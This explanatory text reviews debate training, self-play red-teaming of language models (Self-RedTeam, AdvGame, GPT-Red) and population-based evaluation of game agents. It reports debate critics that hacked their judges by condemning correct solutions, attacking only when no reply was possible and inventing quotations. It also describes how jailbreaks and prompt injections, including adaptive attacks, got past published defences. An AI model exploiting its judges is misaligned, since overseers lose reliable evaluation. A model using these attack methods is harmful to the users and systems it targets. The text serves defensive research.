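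In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model in a similar game, with a small Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

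The solver's accuracy improved anyway. Training of this kind compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem, so only the difference in reward matters. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is a bad judge, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Judge accuracy is the right measure of whether a debate informs the judge, but a developer who wants better answers has to measure the answers separately.

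Wells and colleagues warn against reading much into the improvement, since their main results come from a single random seed and they put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without debate. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model could solve most of the problems at the start, which left less to learn. Both teams, however, see a danger that the critic will exploit the judge. Both critics gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, correct or not, and both spoke last. In the DeepMind experiment, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because confirming them lowered his reward. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it.

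### Does the critic need to train at all?

If debate works because two equally skilled opponents push each other, a critic that gets better at winning should make the solver's answers more accurate. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* without training any models. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. They imitated training the solver by selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest, and imitated training the critic by selecting the most damaging critiques.

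On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Replacing it with the most damaging critique made essentially no further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. Adapting the critic to win therefore added little or nothing to the benefit of having one.

This doesn't fit easily with the DeepMind results, where critics that didn't train did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that a solver in real training can learn tricks that work on many problems, including tricks for getting past a critic that never changes. Selecting among samples can't reproduce this, because it treats every problem separately. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, since sampling noise could hide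 a small benefit. Their debaters also wrote without reasoning first, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which may have led the judge to discount their objections.

### Is it enough that the judge can follow the argument?

Defenders of debate can reply that the judge only has to recognise which side has the better argument, which doesn't require knowing the answer or being as capable as the debaters. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur couldn't have found the moves but can see who won.

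Carro's experiment with human judges supports this reply. The judges had no expertise in the topics, and their accuracy rose by 16 points after they read a debate. It didn't improve when a single copy of Claude argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. But debate differs from Go in an important way, because the winner is determined by the judge's opinion rather than by the rules. In the DeepMind study, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution when facing a weakened judge that couldn't reason before answering. A judge could detect the invented quotations by checking the solution, but this one was easily swayed.

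*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) states that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critique instead of trusting it. A copy of the debater meets the first condition if the judge is weaker. Having equally skilled debaters has no bearing on whether the judge checks the critique.

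More turns can partly make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice reply to Bob's critique brought her accuracy with the weakened judge close to her accuracy with the standard judge and no reply. But her replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, so it isn't clear that the extra turn helped for the right reasons.

### Juries

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that well-matched debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge systematically gets wrong. He proposes replacing the single human judge with a jury, because different people have different blind spots.

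Suppose each of three jurors is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single juror. Now suppose a debater finds a question on which the jurors share a bias, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right. Even if their votes are independent, a larger jury is then less likely to reach the right answer. The majority is right 35% of the time with three jurors and 29% with seven.

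A jury of copies of one model adds little to a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation ρ between such jurors' errors on one benchmark at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By a standard formula, *n* jurors with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so seven jurors are equivalent to about 1.04 at a correlation of 0.95 and 1.35 at 0.7. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent jurors would have.

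Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models that discussed a debate after reading it. In juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% before the discussion to 48.1% after it, a change that could be due to chance. In juries of seven that mixed different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Jurors in the minority often gave in to the majority. Among copies, minority jurors were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6% in juries of seven). In mixed juries, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8% against 11.1%).

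These results favour mixed juries, but the jurors in them differed both in model and in the persona their prompts assigned. Human juries did best by voting without discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined individual people's answers and gave confident answers more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion added no further gain. But people can share biases too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges are swayed by irrelevant starting figures and by hindsight. Different backgrounds or developers therefore don't guarantee that jurors are independent. For a jury of people or models, it would be better to test candidates on questions with known answers and choose those whose mistakes overlap least.

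## Does training a model against its own attacks protect it from other attackers?

In a debate, a copy of the model looks for flaws in an argument. Developers also use models to look for flaws in safety training. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For language models, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attacker makes the model break its rules. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get help that the model should refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads while it works for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

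Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so developers also train language models to write attacks. In self-play red-teaming, the attacker and defender train together, and a single model may play both roles. Whenever the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker has to find another to keep earning reward. Developers hope the defender will also resist attackers it didn't train against.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

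A simpler approach is to collect known attacks, train the model to resist them and test it on a similar collection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading such tests can be. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, had let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but let through 96% of the adapted ones. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automatic graders make mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

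People adapted even better. On a subset of the defences and tasks, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people because there were over 500 of them and only one had to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image recognition, where training has produced real robustness only when the attacks adapted during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. Attacks in self-play red-teaming do adapt during training, but that isn't enough to protect a model from other attackers. The developers of DataSentinel, one of the 12 defences, trained their detector against attacks optimised to evade it and reported that it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues' attack evaded it every time.

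### The Self-RedTeam theorem

Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, is a training method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe each round:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender about which kind it is.
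2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A separate classifier labels the request as harmful or not, and the answer as harmful or not and as a refusal or not.
4. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the opposite, apart from small extra terms for such things as keeping the request's original intent.

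The harmless requests are there because a defender that only ever saw harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

The theorem concerns an idealised version of this game in which an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a safe answer scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal always counts as safe. If the attacker and defender are in a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

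Suppose the attacker and defender are at equilibrium, but some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender must be averaging −1. But the defender could average at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its policy, which means the pair was not at equilibrium.

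"Safe" here means that the reward model rates the answer as safe, so the theorem doesn't cover harmful answers that the reward model rates incorrectly. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. If the game restricts the attacker's prompts, the guarantee covers only attackers under the same restrictions.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For such a model, the same argument shows only that the average score on every prompt is at least 0. The defender could answer a prompt unsafely half the time and excellently the other half, and the attacker would gain nothing by sending it.

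Above all, the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues state themselves.

### When the attacker stops finding anything

During Self-RedTeam's training, the share of harmless answers rose to nearly 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training is heading towards the equilibrium at which, according to the theorem, the defender is safe. But an attack success rate depends on both players, like the werewolves' win rate in a mirror match. It falls if the defender improves or if the attacker stops finding new attacks. An equilibrium requires that no better attack exists, but a low rate in training shows only that this attacker isn't finding one.

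*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a training method in which the attacker can get stuck. The attacker learns from differences in score between its attempts at the same goal, so if every attempt fails equally, it learns nothing, like the chess exploiter that never won a game. When the researchers started both models without prior training in their roles, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. Training the attacker alone beforehand made the final defender safer on all four of the paper's benchmarks, though results varied widely between runs.

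Tests with outside attackers show how much a low training rate can leave undiscovered. X-Teaming is a system that uses GPT-4o to plan attacks over several messages. Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 harmful requests against three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, before and after Self-RedTeam training:

| Model | X-Teaming's success before | X-Teaming's success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 62% |
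| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 66% |

The middle model's improvement was four requests out of 50. The gain may be small partly because Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single message, so training didn't include attacks spread over a conversation. Training helped more against PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single message, and cut its success rates from 22–31% to 11–19%.

### What a changing opponent adds

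Self-play still has advantages over training one side alone. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker's success rate stayed high, but GPT-4o, which was asked to distinguish 35 tactics, classified 86.3% of these attacks as the same one. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Training against a fixed defender keeps rewarding an attack that works, while in self-play the defender soon learns to resist it. Even so, the self-play attacks were only about as varied as if the attacker had used 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

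A defender trained only on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the larger Qwen model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of prompts before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, the two kinds of training did almost equally well (10.4% and 10.6%).

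### Other teams' measurements of Self-RedTeam

Bullwinkel and colleagues' June 2026 comparison of training methods includes Self-RedTeam, but takes the figures for it from a team at Meta. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), that team, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, tested Self-RedTeam alongside their own method, AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as two separate models. The table gives the Meta team's measured attack success rates for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR, TAP and GCG are attack programs that adapt to the target model, while the other four tests use fixed prompts.

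| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, fixed | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN, fixed | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest, fixed | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP, adaptive | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG, adaptive | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Self-RedTeam cut the success rate by over 40% on three of the four fixed tests, but by only about a sixth against PAIR and TAP. The exception is GCG, which needs access to the model's weights and produces unreadable text, and neither training method was designed to resist that. On DAN, Paulus and colleagues found no improvement, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The two teams used different judges, and perhaps different versions of the trained model.

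The choice of judge also affects how to read Bullwinkel and colleagues' table. For HarmBench, it compares Self-RedTeam's 16.8% with the original model's 18.8% under a different judge, which makes Self-RedTeam look almost useless there. Under the same judge as Self-RedTeam, the original model scored 31.6%.

Paulus and colleagues argue that one model shouldn't be both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is itself unsafe. Their results only partly support this. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam uses a similar learning algorithm, but with separate models and different rewards. It scored 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN. Most of the further improvement came with a change in how the models learned, including a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one.

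Training against an attacker that improved also helped, but much less than a technique that smooths the updates. AdvGame's defender scored 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% on the same three tests (lower is better) when the attacker learned to attack, compared with 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% when the attacker learned only the required format. Leaving out the smoothing technique raised the scores to 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0%.

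Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attacker twice the defender's size produced a safer defender than an attacker of equal size (21.2% against 31.7% on WildJailbreak, where lower is safer). An equally capable copy may therefore not be the best training opponent. Both attackers faced a defender that kept adapting, but the method still tended to narrow the range of attacks an attacker used over time. The team suspects this narrowing is why their defenders did relatively poorly on DAN, where about a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

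### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent products. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of OpenAI's models, as follows:

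1. The training program picks a task, such as searching files or writing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and one place where it may insert material, such as a search result.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker couldn't carry out.
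5. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing the original task.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, the attacker did better by probing for the particular weaknesses of the one it faced. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models and replayed the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. Many of these attacks did not work reliably on the other models.

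Testing a model with attacks found against another can therefore understate its weaknesses, to a degree that depends on the two models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded 82–93% of the time against three small models from other developers, although it could adapt to their replies as it went.

### The grid of checkpoints

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the attacker kept improving or only adapted to the latest defender. In a smaller self-play experiment, they saved versions of both at several points and measured how often each saved attacker succeeded against each saved defender.

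The usual training curve shows only attackers and defenders from the same moment in training, which lie on the grid's diagonal. In Wallace and colleagues' self-play runs, this curve fell when the defender learned to resist an attack and rose when the attacker found a new one. A developer who stopped at a dip would report a low attack success rate shortly before it rose again.

In the rest of the grid, later attackers did better against nearly every defender, early or late, so the attacker wasn't forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. These results are good evidence against cycling, but, as with Pollack and Blair's backgammon network, steady progress within one experiment doesn't show how the models would do against opponents from outside it.

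### How GPT-5.6 did on held-out tests

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and every task in which the model works as a programmer. The table shows the main results for prompt injections planted in outside material.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Did the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
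|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and programming tasks | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks from a 2025 public competition | People | No | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

The figure of under 4% comes from an exercise in which GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards, in scenarios based on the public competition. Its success rate fell with each new model. The exercise left out the extra protections around OpenAI's products, so attacking a product should be harder. GPT-Red is a strong attacker in these scenarios, and against the older GPT-5.1 it succeeded in far more of them than the human competitors had. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine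 in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order.

But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, so the test measures how well it resists a familiar attacker. The rate is also an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who could try 50 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios may have no working attack, so the true figure could be much lower.

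The held-out attacks succeeded much more often, nearly half the time in the worst category. Wallace and colleagues chose these attacks because they were strong, and some of the apparent failures are labeling or grading errors. These success rates are still a better guide to unfamiliar situations than the 4%, although GPT-Red wrote the held-out attacks too.

The perfect result against human attacks is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because the competitors wrote their attacks for earlier models and Wallace and colleagues reran the same text on GPT-5.6. Their own experiment with nine models shows that such attacks may fail on a new target only because they were made for another one. Nasr and colleagues' human competitors, by contrast, could see how a defence responded and try again.

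### What outside attackers would add

None of the three tests pits GPT-5.6 against an outside attacker that adapts to it. GPT-Red, the defenders it trained with and GPT-5.6 all belong to one developer's family of models. They probably share training data and methods, and so perhaps some blind spots, even though they aren't copies of one another. In Go, a version of KataGo learned to resist every earlier attacker in a series of attacks and defences, but an attacker from outside the series still beat it.

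An outside team could use another developer's model, or human experts with their own ideas about where to look. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training in image-based attacks, multi-message attacks and jailbreaks, so these are natural places to begin.

OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that external testers and human experts looked for gaps in the model's safeguards, and that an automated search for widely applicable jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU hours. This effort focused on dangerous help with cybersecurity and biology, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

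Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to compare GPT-5.6 with other companies' models. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has kept GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release. *ACEA* (2026) proposes a common arena in which any attacker could meet any defender, which would allow comparisons between companies' models if developers entered them.

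In a direct test, an outside team would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, with a stated budget and the same access and scenarios that GPT-Red had. A success rate below 4% for this attacker too would be good evidence that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist prompt injection in general. If the new attacker succeeded much more often, much of GPT-5.6's apparent robustness would be specific to GPT-Red.

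## Which opponents should an evaluation include?

An attacker that trains against one particular agent is expensive, and its results show only how badly that agent can lose. A developer also wants to know how the agent will do against the opponents it is likely to meet. For this, testers use *population-based testing*, in which the agent plays a pool of different opponents. The pool may contain:

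- rival agents, often in a *round-robin* tournament, where everyone plays everyone else
- past versions of the agent
- exploiters that trained to beat it
- *held-out* opponents, which had no part in its training

The results fill a payoff matrix, and the simplest way to rank the agents is by the average of each row. That average depends on which other agents are in the pool.

### Duplicates in the pool

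Suppose a pool has one player who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average zero. Now a second rock player joins:

| | Rock | Second rock | Paper | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | – | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Second rock** | 0 | – | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | +1 | +1 | – | −1 | +1/3 |
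| **Scissors** | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | −1/3 |

Paper now leads, although no player's strategy has changed. With 100 rock players in the pool, paper would average +0.98. A pool can easily fill with near-duplicates by accident, because the easiest opponents to collect are saved versions from one training run, and many of those play almost alike.

Duplicates distort Elo ratings in the same way. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent's rating rises if the pool gains many copies of an agent it beats. Elo also assumes that a single number per player is enough to predict every result. If players *i* and *j* have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

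1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. The formula also implies that odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1. Rock, paper and scissors break this rule. Elo gives them equal ratings, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in a match like rock against scissors, which rock always wins.

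Real agents can beat each other in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues compared a Go program named Zen with two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which judges positions, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, and the policy version beat Zen in every game. Yet Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers that can represent a cycle, the predicted favourite was right in all three.

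Elo is still widely used. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) mentions Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A single rating does little harm when results are nearly transitive. A tester with a full payoff matrix can check this by counting the groups of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to remove the effect of duplicates. It works like this:

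1. Treat the payoff matrix as a game in its own right. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the pool, and the payoff is that pairing's result.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a mixture of agents that no other choice from the pool beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Score each agent by its average result against that mixture.

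With one rock, one paper and one scissors player, each gets a weight of 1/3. When the second rock player joins, the two rocks share their third and get 1/6 each. Paper's score is then 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0, and scissors also returns to zero. A hundred rock players would share the same third. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of points, which makes no difference here.)

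Including weak agents does no harm either. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's score is its result against that agent. A tester can therefore include every available agent.

One problem with the method is that scores can jump when the results barely change. In one of the paper's examples, three agents beat each other in a circle and all score zero. Balduzzi and colleagues then gradually add differences in overall strength. All three scores stay at zero until the strongest agent stops losing to anyone, and then the second agent's score drops abruptly from 0 to −1.5.

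*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that Nash averaging may base an agent's score on just a few tasks, however much data there is. Because it ignores duplicates, testers also can't give important tasks more weight. Similarly, if 90% of an agent's opponents will play rock, paper is the best choice, and the tester should weight the pool of opponents to match. Nash averaging suits a tester who doesn't know which opponents the agent will face, or who expects them to choose their strategies carefully.

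Neither kind of average can make up for a missing opponent. In a pool of only rock and paper players, Nash averaging puts all its weight on paper and ranks it first, because the data include no games against scissors.

### Policy-space response oracles

One way to find missing opponents is to train them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *policy-space response oracles*, a method that grows a pool step by step. (An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response.)

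1. Start with one policy per player, which acts at random.
2. Play every pairing in the pool and fill in the payoff matrix.
3. Compute a mixture of the policies from the matrix, for example a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2.

If the pool in rock-paper-scissors starts with "always rock", the best response is paper. In a pool of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play only paper, so the best response becomes scissors. Once all three are in the pool, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so training stops instead of cycling as plain self-play can.

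In a two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, this process always reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to collect every strategy in the game first, as it does here. Reinforcement learning only approximates best responses, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, approximate version of training against a growing pool of opponents. In laser tag, two agents with limited views score by hitting each other with beams. When agents that had learned together were instead paired with agents from another training run, their combined score fell by 34% on one small map and by 72% on a larger one. For agents trained with the growing pool, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. In Leduc poker, the pool-trained agents won more against a set of fixed opponents than agents trained with a rival method, but they were also more exploitable. Testing only against the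 fixed opponents would therefore have favored the agents that do worse against a worst-case opponent.

The method takes a lot of compute because it trains a new policy in every round, often from scratch. Researchers were still publishing new versions in 2026, including *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

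### The AlphaStar league

In 2019 DeepMind used a related idea on a much larger scale. Its program AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II in a *league* with three kinds of member:

- Main agents trained against themselves and against saved versions of everyone in the league. These were the agents that DeepMind wanted to make strong.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
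- League exploiters trained against the whole league, to find strategies that none of its members could handle.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of its members, and it reset exploiters so that they would start a new search. An exploiter could play poorly in general, as long as it exposed a weakness that the main agents then had to fix. The resulting agents reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the game's public server.

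*Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler arrangement. One main policy plays itself, its past versions and a group of exploiters that each train against past versions of the main policy. In a simulated battle between two teams, the main policy was much less exploitable than six alternatives. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders for a similar reason, to stop it settling on one narrow kind of attack.

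Every member of a league is a training partner, so good results within it don't replace a test against opponents from outside.

### Does training against a population lower exploitability?

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained an agent against *n* opponents at once. These opponents had the same design and goal, and differed only in their random seeds. Czempin and Gleave then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

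In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat an agent trained by self-play. They needed almost twice as many to beat an agent that had trained with 80 opponents. But training that agent and its 80 opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play, and attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too.

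Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average score fell again after about 20 million steps, so Czempin and Gleave describe self-play as the more robust choice against attackers that train for longer. This shouldn't reassure a developer much, because a real attacker would keep the version that worked best. The more useful finding is that some self-play agents resisted attack well and others didn't, while the population-trained agents were more alike.

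The second game, Simple Push, has a defender who knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor who has to guess from the defender's movements. Training against just two opponents made the aggressor significantly harder to exploit, and using up to 16 brought no clear further gain. Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, and Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many such strategies a game has.

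The results favour populations in one small game and are mixed in the other. Eighty opponents that differ only by seed may also be much less varied than their number suggests.

### Held-out populations

Repeated rock-paper-scissors is a good test of how an agent handles unfamiliar opponents, because most opponents have habits that an observant player can exploit. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, used 43 bots from programming competitions held in the early 2000s. Each game lasts 1,000 rounds. They measured an agent's average score over the whole pool and its average loss to whichever bot beat it by most:

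| Player | Average over the pool | Loss to its worst opponent in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (competition winner) | +288 | 4 |
| PhasenBott | +232 | 112 |
| Shofar | +152 | 17 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

PhasenBott has a much better average than Shofar but a worst-case loss that is nearly seven times as large. Lanctot and colleagues combine the two measures by subtracting the loss from the average, which puts Shofar ahead by 135 to 121. Equal weighting is a choice, as they acknowledge, and a developer who cares mainly about typical opponents could reasonably prefer PhasenBott. (The 9 for random play comes from taking the highest of many noisy results.)

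Testing against a pool's strongest opponent also understates how much an agent can lose. When the team trained exploiters against each bot, the best exploiter won 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the pool.

To test generalisation, Lanctot and colleagues trained a learning agent against 33 of the bots and tested it on the other ten, using 50 different splits. Agents averaged 120 to 130 points against bots they had not trained against, while an agent trained and tested on the same bots averaged about 220. Testing only on familiar opponents would have overstated the agents' score against new ones by roughly three-quarters.

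Standard reinforcement learning agents that had trained only against a second learner of the same type averaged at most 18 points against the pool of opponents, little better than uniform random play. The language model Chinchilla, which had no training on the task, averaged 201 just by predicting each opponent's next move from the game so far.

DeepMind's Melting Pot, a benchmark from 2021, applies held-out testing to groups. A developer trains agents in a multiplayer game, such as one with a shared resource, and the benchmark tests them alongside background agents they never encountered in training. In some tests the developer's agents are the majority, and in others a single one joins a group of background agents. The mix matters in social games because an agent may do well among copies of itself but badly as a newcomer to another group.

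### When outside opponents and internal rankings disagree

*Alpha-Kitten* clearly illustrates how much the choice of pool matters. It trains agents for Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing the wrong card without a counter. Most of its training recipes begin with a network that copies several teachers and then plays in a league against fixed opponents and a growing number of saved versions of itself. Like AlphaStar's, the league favours even matches. It assigns a weight of x(1 − x) to an opponent that the learner beats with frequency *x*.

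Two of the recipes, A and A-plus, differ in a single setting. In A-plus, 40% of the draws are restricted to the fixed opponents. Without this rule, saved versions gradually crowd them out. Here are the results for these two recipes and for B-grpo, which produced the champion:

| Recipe | Language models' wins against it | Its wins against random play | Its wins against a rule-based bot | Average rank in the 20-agent playoff |
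|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The three A-plus agents did better than every other recipe against all four outside opponents, but finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Across all 20 agents, playoff rank was almost unrelated to success against the two language models (rank correlation −0.12).

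The paper suggests that A-plus learned to handle unfamiliar play, while agents that mostly met their own past versions learned to beat strong players that play alike. The evidence is weaker than four first places suggest. The random player and the rule-based bot were among the league's fixed opponents, so A-plus had practised against them more than A had. Only the two language models were unfamiliar, and both were weak; one won just half its games against random play. A-plus may simply be better at exploiting poor play. Testing against a strong outside opponent would help separate these explanations, as would more training runs, since each recipe used only one seed.

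Even within one pool, the winner depended on how the paper ranked the agents. In a round robin of 50 agents, one agent won the largest share of games but came eighth by the number of opponents it beat, because it won heavily against weak agents and lost narrowly to strong ones. In 15% of all possible trios among the top 20, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

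### Searching for situations

A tester can also keep the opponents fixed and vary where the game starts. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this with their method, MADRID. They tested TiZero, a team of agents that had learned simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days, partly by self-play. MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 saved versions of TiZero and three built-in bots.

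1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell and each reference policy, store a starting situation.
2. Pick a stored situation and shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Let the reference policy play TiZero from there, and let TiZero play its own copy from the same situation.
4. Subtract TiZero's result from the reference policy's. If the difference is larger than the one stored for that cell, keep the new situation.

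A goal counts as +1 for the side that scores and −1 for the other. The match between copies is a useful baseline here because a team with the ball in front of an open goal will probably score whoever controls it. Subtracting the baseline score removes that advantage and leaves the difference in how the agents play.

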